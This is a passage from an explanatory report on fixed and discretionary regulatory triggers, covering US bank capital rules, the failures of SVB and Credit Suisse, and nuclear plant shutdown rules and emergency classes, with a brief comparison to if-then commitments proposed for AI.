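| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | Must submit a plan to restore its capital; faces limits on dividends, growth, acquisitions and new branches |
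| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Supervisor must also impose a further measure, such as a sale of shares, a merger or new management; limits on executives' pay |
| Critically undercapitalized | – | – | Tangible equity at 2% of total assets or less | Receivership, normally within 90 days |

Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' money, and total capital adds weaker kinds such as some long-term debt. The total capital and Tier 1 ratios count safer assets at less than full value, while the leverage ratio counts every asset in full. A bank must pass all three tests to be adequately capitalized, so one with 9 percent total capital and 6 percent Tier 1 capital is still undercapitalized if its leverage ratio is 3.5 percent. Regulators have since raised the Tier 1 thresholds and added a test of common equity, the strongest form of capital. A well-capitalized bank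 now needs 6.5 percent common equity. The 2 percent threshold for the lowest category is unchanged in *Prompt Corrective Action* (2024), a manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

In receivership the FDIC takes control of the bank and sells it or winds it up. The supervisor can depart from the 90-day rule only if it and the FDIC agree that another course would protect the insurance fund better.

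The trigger is close to automatic. Officials still have to confirm the figures and choose among some of the penalties, but they must act. The law also lets them treat an unsafe bank as if it were in a lower category, and set standards for management, pay and loan quality. Congress left nearly everything except the duty to act on capital to their discretion, and GAO found that they made little use of the power to enforce those standards.

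### The bank failures of 2008 to 2010

The rule had an easy first 15 years, and no insured bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007. Then 157 failed in 2010 alone. For GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), the agency traced all 569 banks that fell into the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010:

| Outcome by September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
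| Dissolved with little or no loss to the insurance fund | 46 |
| Open, adequately capitalized and off the problem list | 30 |

Another 25 banks failed without ever being classed as undercapitalized. All 270 banks that failed after entering the process caused losses to the insurance fund, with a median loss of 27.7 percent of assets. The median for the other 25 was 29.1 percent. When GAO adjusted for the banks' prior condition, the process appeared to reduce losses by one to three percentage points, but a difference that small could have been due to chance.

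These results are poor for a rule meant to save the fund money, but they don't prove the rule had no value. Every American bank was subject to it, so GAO had no exempt banks for comparison. FDIC officials said many banks kept extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and a bank that survived for that reason would not appear among the 569.

The main weakness was that capital is a lagging indicator, meaning that it changes only after the trouble it is supposed to reveal has begun. Suppose the bank with $80 million of capital has lent $90 million to property developers, and they stop paying in the spring. The ratio stays at 8 percent while the bank negotiates with them and values the half-built houses. In the autumn it accepts that it will recover only a third of the money and records a loss of $60 million. It now has $20 million of capital and $940 million of assets, a ratio of 2.1 percent.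 The bank has gone from a comfortable ratio to almost the point of closure in one set of accounts. Nearly half of the banks that failed in GAO's study had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less.

Problems showed up earlier in other figures. At the end of 2007, bad loans and repossessed property made up 3.18 percent of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1 percent at healthy banks. GAO built a statistical model from bad loans, earnings, liquid assets, unstable funding and capital. In early 2008, the model's estimated chance of failure within a year averaged 20 percent for banks that would fail without triggering the rule, and about 3 percent for healthy banks.

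Supervisors often knew about the problems too. Of 252 failed banks that GAO reviewed, 82.5 percent had been on a supervisor's watch or review list within two years of failing. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days. In many cases supervisors took no enforcement action, or took it only in the last days before the bank failed or crossed a capital threshold. They still tended to wait when the capital rule did not yet require them to act. A review by inspectors general, Federal Reserve OIG (2011), concluded that supervisors had applied the rule appropriately, but that its dependence on capital had limited its effectiveness.

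GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers other than capital, and 23 of the 29 specialists it surveyed wanted the framework changed. An earlier trigger would also catch some healthy banks, which might then cut lending or pay for measures they did not need. GAO also warned against relying on commercial property loans, the main weakness in the 2008 crisis, because the next crisis might start elsewhere. The 2023 crisis started with government-backed bonds, which almost nobody expected to default.

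### How Silicon Valley Bank stayed well capitalized

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Those companies received a surge of investment during the pandemic, and the bank's assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. SVB put much of the new money into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) records that rates then rose from 0.25 percent in March 2022 to 4.5 percent in December. Higher rates make existing bonds worth less. A ten-year bond that costs $100 and pays 1.5 percent a year would sell for about $76 once new ones paid 4.5 percent.

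Two accounting rules kept these losses out of the capital ratio. The bank classified most of the bonds as "held to maturity", which let it value them at cost. It had to report the rest, classified as "available for sale", at market value, but banks of its size could choose to exclude losses on such bonds from regulatory capital, and SVB had done so. The Federal Reserve later calculated the effect of that choice on the parent group, nearly all of whose assets were in the bank. The last row below also includes the loss on the held-to-maturity bonds, which was about $15 billion according to the group's annual report. It applies the same tax adjustment as the Federal Reserve's figure.

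| Losses counted, end of 2022 | Common equity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None, as reported | $13.7 billion | 12.1% |
| Bonds available for sale | $11.8 billion | 10.4% |
| All bonds | Less than $1 billion | Less than 1% |

SVB's reported capital ratio was about two percentage points above the average for large banks. In 2023 regulators proposed making all banks with more than $100 billion in assets count unrealized losses on available-for-sale bonds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Banks’ Unrealized Losses, Part 2* (2023). That would have lowered SVB's ratio to 10.4 percent, still far above the level for a well-capitalized bank.

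The case for leaving out the larger loss is reasonable, but it assumes that the bank can hold its bonds until they mature. A government-backed bond held to maturity repays in full, so its price in the meantime need not matter. If every price change counted, capital ratios would swing with interest rates, and banks might cut lending for no lasting reason. But about 94 percent of SVB's deposits were above the insurance limit, which gave those depositors a strong reason to withdraw before others did. The capital ratio did not reflect how quickly they could withdraw.

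On Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's parent group announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a $1.8 billion loss and planned to raise new capital. The next day, customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits and almost three times the bank's capital. The bank expected requests for another $100 billion on Friday, and California's regulator closed it that morning. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* attributes the speed of the withdrawals partly to social media and to a small network of investors whose companies withdrew together. The bank collapsed in less than two days, and the rule that normally allows 90 days for closing a bank played no part, which makes this a missed activation in the terms used for the flood rule.

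GAO's preferred model might also have missed the risk at SVB. In the data from 2008, banks with more securities were less likely to fail, because they could sell those securities for cash. Securities made up 55 percent of the SVB group's assets, compared with 25 percent at similar banks, so the group would have looked unusually safe on that measure. A trigger based on bad loans would not have helped either, because the bonds were not bad loans.

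### What supervisors knew about the bank

Information about the bond losses was available because SVB reported the market value of its held-to-maturity bonds every quarter, as the economist Kupiec (2023) pointed out in testimony to the Senate. He called it "shocking" that examiners had not appreciated how rising rates were affecting the bonds. He added that nearly all the examiners' recommendations concerned the bank's models and internal procedures, and that none dealt with its actual exposure.

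The Federal Reserve (2023) largely accepted the criticism of its staff. Its review blamed SVB's managers first, but found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had done too little about those they found. Supervisors gave the bank satisfactory ratings until the summer of 2022. The ABA Banking Journal (2023), citing GAO's findings, reported that the San Francisco Fed began preparing an enforcement action that August and had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later. Supervisors had identified problems at SVB and at Signature Bank, a New York bank that failed the same weekend, as early as 2018. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that they had issued no enforcement actions, partly because the Federal Reserve's procedures were unclear about when a concern should lead to one.

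Some stricter requirements depended on a bank's size, and these came too late for SVB. A 2018 law and the rules that followed it had raised the size at which the toughest standards applied and allowed banks long transition periods. SVB had passed $100 billion in assets by 2021, but its first Federal Reserve stress test, which estimates a bank's losses in a severe recession, was not due until 2024. Under the older rules, it would have faced one in 2020. It would also have needed more cash and easily sold assets, and the Federal Reserve estimated that it would have been about $14 billion short of that requirement in February 2023. However, SVB might have stayed smaller or held different assets under the older rules, as the Federal Reserve's review acknowledged.

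### The systemic risk exception

The FDIC must normally handle a failed bank in the way that costs the insurance fund least, which can leave uninsured depositors with losses. Congress foresaw in 1991 that this strict rule might sometimes do harm, so it included a systemic risk exception. The exception lets the FDIC protect those depositors if the least costly option would seriously damage the economy or financial stability. This trigger is discretionary. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend using it, and the Treasury secretary must approve it after consulting the president.

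They did all this over one weekend. On Sunday 12 March 2023, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved the exception for both SVB and Signature, so all their depositors could get their money on Monday. The banks' shareholders received no protection. The FDIC first estimated the total loss from the two failures at $22.5 billion, of which $19.2 billion came from covering uninsured deposits, according to regreport.info's *Fed set to release Silicon Valley Bank review findings Friday* (2023). The law required other banks to repay that part through a special charge.

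Requiring three separate approvals evidently did not prevent quick action, and it makes casual use of the exception less likely. Nobody can know how many other banks would have lost their deposits that Monday without the exception. But the exception also weakened a useful source of caution, because a company with $50 million in one bank has less reason to examine that bank's accounts if it expects the government to protect the whole sum.

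### The countercyclical capital buffer

Prompt corrective action begins when a bank is already weak. The countercyclical capital buffer is meant to make banks build up extra capital during a lending boom, so that regulators can release it in a downturn. The Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, introduced the buffer in 2010. Its guide starts from the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the debt of households and companies as a percentage of national income, minus the long-run trend of that percentage. The guide sets the buffer at zero up to a gap of 2 points and at 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets from a gap of 10 points. Between those figures,

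buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) ÷ 8.

Suppose private debt is 156 percent of GDP and the trend is 150 percent. The gap is 6 points, and the guide gives 2.5 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.25 percent. A bank with €200 billion of risk-weighted assets would have to hold another €2.5 billion of capital. Banks usually have a year to comply with an increase, while a cut takes effect at once.

The formula works badly in a downturn. If GDP then falls by 5 percent and debt stays the same, the debt ratio rises from 156 to about 164 percent. The gap widens to roughly 14 points, so the guide gives the maximum buffer in the middle of a recession. The Basel Committee knew about this problem and left national authorities to set the final rate and decide when to release the buffer, so the formula is advisory and the trigger is discretionary.

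Many authorities held off on building a buffer because their indicators never showed a boom. By early 2020 about a dozen European countries and Hong Kong had a buffer in force. The rate was 2.5 percent in Sweden and Norway, 2 percent in Hong Kong and 1 percent in Britain. Britain had built its buffer even though its credit gap was negative, because the Bank of England looked at other risks too. The United States, Japan and most of the large euro-area economies had little or nothing to release.

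When the pandemic came, Sweden and Britain cut their buffers to zero and Norway and Hong Kong cut theirs to 1 percent, all within days. The Bank of England estimated that its cut could support up to £190 billion of lending, though actual lending depended on whether banks wanted to use that capacity. The Basel Committee's later evaluation found some signs that releasing buffers had supported lending, but governments were guaranteeing many loans at the same time, so the separate effect of the buffers is uncertain.

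The US Federal Reserve had never raised its buffer above zero. Its policy was to do so only when risks to the financial system were "meaningfully above normal", and its officials argued that permanent requirements and stress tests already kept capital high. In March 2019 the board voted to leave the buffer at zero, with one governor, Lael Brainard, dissenting. SVB would have been subject to the buffer under the rules before 2019, but at zero it would have added nothing to the bank's capital.

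Several countries have since stopped waiting for the gap to widen. They set a positive neutral rate, which requires banks to hold a buffer even in ordinary times so that regulators can release it after an unexpected shock. Britain's rate is 2 percent, and the Basel Committee endorsed the approach as an option in 2022. Spain's first buffer, of 0.5 percent, took effect in October 2025. Banks must hold extra capital in years when no danger is visible, which may make loans slightly more expensive, but authorities no longer have to recognise a boom in time. They still have to decide when to release the buffer, but a pandemic or a banking panic is much easier to recognise than an excess of credit.

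### Credit Suisse and the viability clause

Banks can also raise capital by selling bonds that absorb losses in a crisis. Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, had issued about 16.5 billion Swiss francs of "additional tier 1" (AT1) bonds. Holders would lose their money if the bank's common-equity ratio fell to a set level of 7 percent or lower, or if there was a "viability event", which broadly meant that the bank needed a write-off or extraordinary public support to survive.

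Credit Suisse's last annual capital ratio before its collapse was 14.1 percent, far above the first trigger. Like SVB, it was losing depositors while its capital ratio looked sound. On 19 March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take it over with state support. The supervisor, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds, relying partly on an emergency power that the government had created that day. The holders of these bonds got nothing, while shareholders, who normally lose everything first, received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs.

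About 3,000 bondholders appealed, and on 1 October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order (summarised in the court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). It held that no viability event had occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the state's support had given it cash without directly affecting its capital. It also found that no statute clearly authorised such a serious interference with property, and that the new emergency power was unconstitutional. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the court rejected FINMA's argument that its order was a political act of state security, which no court could review.

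The court did not decide whether bondholders would get their money back. FINMA (2025) announced an appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, and the lower court suspended the other cases in the meantime. The appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

Other rulings have favoured the government. The Supreme Court upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue when it dismissed a claim for damages against the state (Feller and Frey, 2026, *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*). In October 2026 it also ruled that the finance department had lawfully cancelled bonuses for senior Credit Suisse managers. Bilanz reports that the Supreme Court criticised the lower court for reading the law too narrowly and overlooking the legislature's intent. That may encourage FINMA, but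 a bonus is a weaker claim than a bond, and the bonus and bond cases concern different provisions.

The viability clause let officials act even when the capital ratio looked healthy. But it did not specify whether a shortage of cash counted as a threat to viability, and more than three years later neither the bondholders nor the state knew who would bear the loss. A clearer definition would have been easy to write before the crisis. JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025) reports that the government published new provisions on the day of the ruling. The provisions define FINMA's powers in a viability event and give AT1 bondholders priority over shareholders.

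### Whether to keep the fixed rules

The capital ratio did not reveal the problems at SVB or Credit Suisse, but giving supervisors more discretion would mostly have added to powers they were already failing to use. American supervisors already had the power to act on SVB's other weaknesses and had not finished doing so. The same was true of many banks on the watch lists before 2010.

Regulators who spoke to GAO in 2011 said the capital rule helped state officials close a bank when they were under pressure to give it more time. They said the 90-day limit let the FDIC show the bank to possible buyers, who then bid more for it, and that the rule made the American supervisory agencies treat similar banks alike. Industry critics replied that the threat of closure frightens off investors who might have rescued a bank, and that forcing many banks to rebuild capital in a recession can make the recession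 worse. Some also thought that large banks got more time than small ones, which is a complaint about exceptions to the rule.

Keeping the capital thresholds as a backstop and adding earlier ones is more promising. In 2024 GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring triggers not based on capital. It repeated the suggestion that November, when the Federal Reserve had not yet clarified its procedures for moving from a warning to enforcement. Regulators had considered such triggers after the 2011 report but adopted none. Such triggers are hard to choose, as SVB shows, but a simple combination of fast growth, uninsured deposits and unrealised losses would have marked the bank as unusual well before March 2023. Crossing a threshold could require a supervisor to act within a month or explain in writing why not. It need not close the bank, so a false activation would do fairly little harm.

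In October 2025 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two US bank supervisors, proposed reserving formal criticism and enforcement mainly for practices that have caused material financial harm or are likely to. Supporters want examiners to spend less time on paperwork, and they can fairly cite the SVB examiners' concentration on internal procedures. But supervisors may then wait until harm is easy to prove, and by that time it has usually lowered the bank's capital ratio too.

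In Europe the debate is about simplifying the buffers. In December 2025 the European Central Bank recommended merging the layers of capital above the minimum into two, one that authorities could release in a crisis and one that would always stay in place.

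## Nuclear plant limits, emergency classes and shutdown orders

Bank supervisors often delayed when the law let them choose when to act. Nuclear rules leave fewer such choices to officials. Instruments stop a reactor within seconds, the operating licence gives staff a fixed number of hours to repair failed equipment, and written thresholds determine when staff declare an emergency. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the plants, can also order one to close. In 2001 it drafted such an order for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio but never issued it, and the plant turned out to have a hole in the lid of its reactor.

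### Automatic shutdown

A reactor's protection system continuously measures quantities such as power, coolant pressure and temperature. If a reading passes a preset value, called a set point, the system releases the control rods, which drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. Engineers call this a scram or trip. In many American reactors, one set point is about 109 percent of full power. Designers place it below the level that could damage the fuel, to allow for instrument error and the time the rods take to fall.

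A typical system has four sensors for each quantity and scrams the reactor when any two of them pass the set point. Suppose each sensor independently has a 1 in 100 chance of missing a real emergency and a 1 in 100 chance of raising a false alarm in a given period. The four-sensor system misses an emergency only if at least three sensors fail, a chance of about 4 in a million. It scrams needlessly only if at least two sensors give false alarms, a chance of about 6 in 10,000. Extra sensors therefore reduce both missed and false activations, as a second river gauge would in the flood example.

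This arithmetic holds only if the parts fail independently, and sometimes they don't. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the sensors triggered the scram signal, but the two circuit breakers that should have released the rods both stuck. An operator scrammed the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later.

A scram, or emergency shutdown, stops the chain reaction but not the heat from radioactive decay. That heat starts at 6 or 7 percent of full power and is still about half a percent a day later, which is 15 megawatts in a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. The reactors that melted at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 had all scrammed as designed. Their fuel melted because cooling failed afterwards, when the response depended on people's decisions.

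### Technical specifications

Every American nuclear plant's licence includes technical specifications, which set safety limits and list the equipment that must work while the reactor is running. Each requirement on that list is called a limiting condition for operation. If the plant stops meeting one, its staff must fix the problem within a set time or shut the reactor down.

Electrical power is a good example, because pumps need it to cool the fuel. The NRC's standard specifications for a common type of reactor require two connections to the outside grid and two emergency diesel generators. They allow these repair times:

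| What has failed | Time allowed for repair |
|---|---|
| One grid connection, or one diesel | 72 hours |
| One grid connection and one diesel | 12 hours |
| Both grid connections | 24 hours |
| Both diesels | 2 hours |
| Any three of the four | None: shutdown must begin within an hour |

Suppose a diesel generator fails at 8 a.m. on Monday. If it still doesn't work at 8 a.m. on Thursday, the operators must stop the chain reaction by 2 p.m. that day and bring the reactor to a cold state by 8 p.m. on Friday. If they repair the generator on Wednesday, the restriction ends without anyone having to declare the danger over.

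A nuclear plant's operating limits are closer than any other widely used rule to an enforceable version of the if-then commitments proposed for AI. The owner accepts the condition, the deadline and the consequence before the reactor starts, and no official has to make a finding for the consequence to apply. Staff must start each diesel generator regularly to show that it works, NRC inspectors are stationed at every plant, and the owner must notify the NRC within four hours of beginning a shutdown that the specifications require. An owner who ignores a deadline violates the licence and risks a fine or a more severe penalty. At the owner's request, the NRC can waive a deadline if shutting down would be more dangerous than continuing to run.

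The indicator also differs from the one in Karnofsky's AI example, a dangerous ability that testers struggle to measure. The diesel rule is based on the reactor being dangerous at all times, so its indicator is whether the safeguard starts, which is easier to test. An AI rule could similarly allow a developer to run a powerful model only while certain protections pass regular tests. Someone would still have to decide which models are powerful enough to need those protections.

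### Three Mile Island and the emergency classes

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down within seconds. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape. A control-room light led the operators to think the valve had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling water.

The shift supervisor declared a site emergency just before 7 a.m., almost three hours after the accident began, and the station manager declared a general emergency at 7:24. When plant staff first telephoned the NRC's regional office, they reached an answering service. Two days later NRC officials recommended an evacuation after misunderstanding a radiation reading taken directly above the plant. The governor eventually advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and about 144,000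 people in the wider area left.

In 1980 the NRC required all plants to use the same four emergency classes. Each plant also has a list of emergency action levels, the readings or events that put it in a given class. The examples here again concern electrical power:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may be declining | No grid power for 15 minutes |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or could | Only one source of power left for 15 minutes |
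| Site area emergency | Major failure of the systems that protect the public | No grid or emergency power for 15 minutes |
| General emergency | Fuel is melting or soon may, and radiation could escape | No power, and little prospect of restoring it before the fuel overheats |

Once the control room has indications that the plant has passed an action level, its staff have 15 minutes to declare the emergency. They then have another 15 minutes to notify state and local governments. The regulations forbid them to treat the first 15 minutes as a grace period to fix the problem and avoid a declaration. In a general emergency they must also recommend protective measures, such as evacuation, but state or local officials decide whether to order them.

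The person in charge can also declare an emergency that no listed level covers, but cannot use that judgement to declare less than the list requires. The thresholds for an unusual event, the lowest class, can be set low because a needless declaration leads to little more than telephone calls and some embarrassment.

Nuclear plants practise emergency decisions frequently, and at least every two years they hold a large exercise with state and local governments. The NRC tracks how often staff classify the emergency, notify governments and recommend protective measures correctly and on time. A plant whose success rate over two years falls below 90 percent gets a worse rating and extra inspections. WHO, by contrast, forms an emergency committee only when an outbreak might warrant declaring an emergency.

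### Coloured findings and the action matrix

The NRC also looks for plants that are slowly becoming less safe. Its Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000, colour-codes problems by how much they increase the estimated yearly chance of reactor core damage. Green means an increase of less than 1 in a million, white up to 1 in 100,000, yellow up to 1 in 10,000, and red anything higher. Plants also report figures such as the number of unplanned scrams, and more than three in 7,000 hours of operation (roughly ten months) counts as white.

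A published table, the action matrix, turns the colours into a response:

| Plant's results | NRC's response |
|---|---|
| All green | Routine inspections |
| One or two white | Extra inspection of the causes |
| One yellow, or three white in the same area of safety | Broader inspection |
| One red, several yellow, or long-lasting problems | Inspection of the whole plant, and possibly orders |
| Performance the NRC judges unacceptable | Plant may not operate |

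The first four rows apply almost automatically once the colours are known. The last row is discretionary, and so is much of the choice of colour.

### The Davis-Besse shutdown order

In early 2001 the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of the nozzles, the tubes that carry control rods through the reactor's lid. If a crack went all the way round, the pressure could eject the nozzle and let cooling water escape. The NRC identified 12 reactors that already had cracks or were highly susceptible to them. In August it asked their owners to inspect the nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. The inspection required a shutdown.

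FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to keep the plant running until it refuelled at the end of March 2002. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had turned out to have cracked nozzles. *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (NRC Inspector General, 2002) reports that staff then drafted an order to shut the plant by 31 December 2001, the agency's lawyers raised no objection, and the commissioners received the order on 21 November.

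The commissioners' advisers asked why the reactor would be less safe on 5 January than on 31 December. The staff had no good answer, because they had chosen the date for practical reasons, including a shortage of inspection equipment. The same objection could be made to almost any deadline. A better question was whether the plant could run safely without an inspection, and the answer was already in the draft order.

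On 27 November an NRC manager telephoned FirstEnergy's president to ask what the company could offer instead. FirstEnergy proposed to shut down by 16 February 2002, the earliest date it could get new fuel. It also offered to lower the coolant temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit and assign an operator to respond to a leak. The next day a group of NRC managers and specialists held two votes. In the first, three people still wanted the order. In the second, everyone agreed that a nozzle was unlikely to break off before 16 February, and the NRC dropped the order.

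One of the three, the risk analyst Steven Long, wrote in *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* (2003) that the managers had outnumbered the technical reviewers. He had agreed that an ejected nozzle was unlikely, which is a weaker claim than that there was no significant safety concern.

A risk calculation also supported the delay. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reconstructs it:

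- chance that a cracked nozzle causes a serious leak: about 1 in 50 per year;
- chance that such a leak damages the core: about 1 in 370;
- chance of both: about 1 in 18,500 per year.

The NRC estimated the added risk for the extra seven weeks at about 1 in 200,000, although simple multiplication gives a figure closer to 1 in 140,000. Even the NRC's lower estimate was ten times the level in its guidance for temporarily relaxing a plant's specifications. Long also pointed out that the same method would not have justified letting the plant run from August to December, so it made little sense to use it for a further delay.

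The calculation also left out corrosion. When FirstEnergy inspected the reactor in March 2002, it removed about 900 pounds of boric acid deposits and found a cavity the size of a pineapple. Coolant had leaked through a cracked nozzle and corroded through six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a third of an inch thick held back the coolant, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

The Inspector General concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay "in large part" to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that NRC staff had informally demanded "absolute proof" of a problem, although the law let the agency act whenever it lacked reasonable assurance of safety. The plant's technical specifications required a shutdown within 30 hours of finding a leak of this kind, but nobody could confirm one while the reactor was running. GAO called this a Catch-22 and found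 that the NRC had no guidance on when to order a shutdown and had instead used its rules for amending licences. In 28 years, the agency had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, after finding control-room staff asleep in 1987.

The commissioners rejected most of this. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, their chairman, Meserve (2003), replied that the August request had always allowed owners to justify a later date, and that the draft order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to do so. The cracks were within the range the staff had predicted. He thought it unfair to judge a decision about cracks by corrosion that nobody had known about.

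That is a reasonable defence of the staff's forecast. The order would have closed the plant only 47 days sooner, and most of the cavity must already have been there by then. But the defence doesn't answer Long's objection that the NRC was asking for evidence that only an inspection could produce. An order to inspect needs less proof than a finding that the owner has broken the rules. The fear of a court fight was also misplaced, because FirstEnergy's president told investigators that he would have shut the plant after a telephone call.

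The more serious failure had lasted for years. NRC inspectors had seen boric acid on the lid and clogged air filters without recognising what they meant, and the agency rated FirstEnergy a good performer, which led to fewer inspections. The plant's specifications allowed one gallon a minute of leakage from unknown sources, but the leak that made the cavity was probably only about 0.025 gallons a minute. An NRC task force later recommended setting lower leakage levels at which the agency's staff would intervene in stages.

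FirstEnergy had supplied much of the evidence that the plant was safe. In 2006 it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. The action matrix did not help after the discovery either, because almost a year later the NRC still could not estimate the risk well enough to choose a colour. The agency had intervened without a colour rating and kept the plant closed until March 2004.

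### Fukushima

Japan passed a nuclear emergency law after a fatal accident at a fuel plant in 1999. As written, the law gave the government little discretion. If an operator reported certain conditions, such as a loss of emergency cooling, the responsible minister had to inform the prime minister, who had to declare an emergency immediately.

| 11 March 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:46 | An earthquake strikes and the running reactors scram |
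| About 15:40 | The tsunami has cut off nearly all power at the plant |
| 16:45 | The operator, TEPCO, reports that it cannot confirm emergency cooling at two reactors |
| 19:03 | The government declares a nuclear emergency |
| 21:23 | The government orders people within 3 kilometres to leave |

Prime Minister Naoto Kan declared the emergency two hours and 18 minutes after the report that required him to. Before doing so, he questioned officials about the situation and the legal basis for a declaration, then left for a meeting with other party leaders. According to TEPCO's later analysis, fuel damage in the first reactor began at about the time he made the declaration.

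It is hard to know how much harm the delay did. The prefecture had ordered a smaller evacuation half an hour before the government's, and no declaration could have restored the plant's power. But after the report, the declaration had to wait for a busy head of government, whereas in the United States someone at the plant must make it within 15 minutes. American plants also rehearse declarations far more often than any prime minister could.

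The accident's rating on the International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs from 1 to 7, took even longer to reflect its severity. Japan's regulator gave it a provisional 4 on 12 March, then raised it to 5 on 18 March and to 7, the level of Chernobyl, on 12 April. Most of the radiation had escaped in March, and the French regulator had publicly rated the accident 6 within days. Japanese officials were waiting for estimates of the total release, which were hard to make while instruments had no power. The scale exists to inform the public and triggers no legal duties, so the late rating did not delay any evacuation. But for a month, the published rating understated the accident's severity.

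### The NRC's reforms since May 2025

President Trump's Executive Order 14300, of 23 May 2025, told the NRC to rewrite its regulations, license reactors faster and remove unnecessary burdens from the Reactor Oversight Process. It allowed 18 months for final rules, until November 2026. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026) reported that the first major change to the reactor regulations became final only in October 2026. The change lets applicants use data from reactors that other government departments have tested.

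Oversight of existing plants has changed faster. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners voted for changes to inspections. Together with others made in 2025 or proposed for security, these changes cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Inspectors will also record fewer problems of very low significance. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that one type of inspection team will shrink from four people to two. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that in April the commissioners decided that by 2028 plants will run their own mock-attack drills while the NRC observes.

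The agency has also shortened its procedure for staff who disagree with a decision. Long and his two colleagues chose not to use such a procedure in 2001. In September 2026 the agency proposed a broad revision that would change how it imposes new requirements on existing plants and which non-emergency events they must report (Hale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). A rule announced in November limits its independent safety committee's reviews to novel or safety-significant matters (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

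The March vote dealt with routine inspections and the screening of findings, and a green finding never moved a plant down the action matrix anyway. But the NRC may lose information about small problems. Its earlier cuts are a worrying precedent. In 1999 it closed the office that studied operating experience to save resources, and in 2000 it dropped its inspection procedure for boric acid corrosion because inspectors had rarely used it. More inspection hours alone would not have prevented the corrosion at Davis-Besse, though, because inspectors there saw the deposits and did not understand them. The NRC's staff are due to assess the combined effect of the changes by December 2028.

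### Whether fixed rules cost more than they protect

Plant owners have long argued that fixed steps make them spend heavily on minor risks. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses about $960,000 each day it is shut down. If it shuts down because one diesel generator was not back in service within 72 hours, the public gains little if the other generator and both grid connections still work. Shutting down also carries risks, because operators must change the reactor's state while part of its backup power is unavailable. Owners fund most of the NRC's budget through fees, so they pay for an extra inspection as well as the staff time it takes.

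The NRC now accepts much of this argument for inspections. Its review found that several inspection areas took many hours and produced very few findings, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the changes "right-size" oversight (ANS's *NRC adopts ROP updates*). Few findings can mean that an inspection is pointless or that it keeps owners careful, and the number of findings alone doesn't show which.

Plant owners prefer to set repair deadlines by calculating the risk from the equipment that is actually out of service. Engineers set the original 72-hour deadline largely by judgement, so a good calculation could well be more accurate. But the Davis-Besse calculation, though precise, omitted the corrosion that mattered. Long, who had promoted risk analysis at the NRC for 16 years, wanted the agency to keep procedures that work when reliable risk figures are unavailable. Since 2007 the NRC has let some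 plants calculate their own repair times, up to a fixed maximum of 30 days, so a plant that miscalculates must still repair the equipment or shut down by then.

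## The Defense Production Act and wartime economic controls

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the US president put government orders ahead of a company's other work, allocate scarce materials and pay for new factories. Congress passed it in September 1950, eleven weeks after war began in Korea. To issue a DPA order, the president only has to consider it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Companies therefore have much less warning than the staff of a nuclear plant, who know in advance which reading will shut the reactor.

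The original act had seven titles. Four let the government requisition property, set ceilings on prices and wages, settle labour disputes and restrict consumer and housing loans. Congress let those four expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. The other three still exist.

### How the powers work

| Power | What the government may do | What the president or a delegate must find |
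|---|---|---|
| Priorities (Title I) | Make a company accept an order and fill it before others | That this is necessary or appropriate for national defense |
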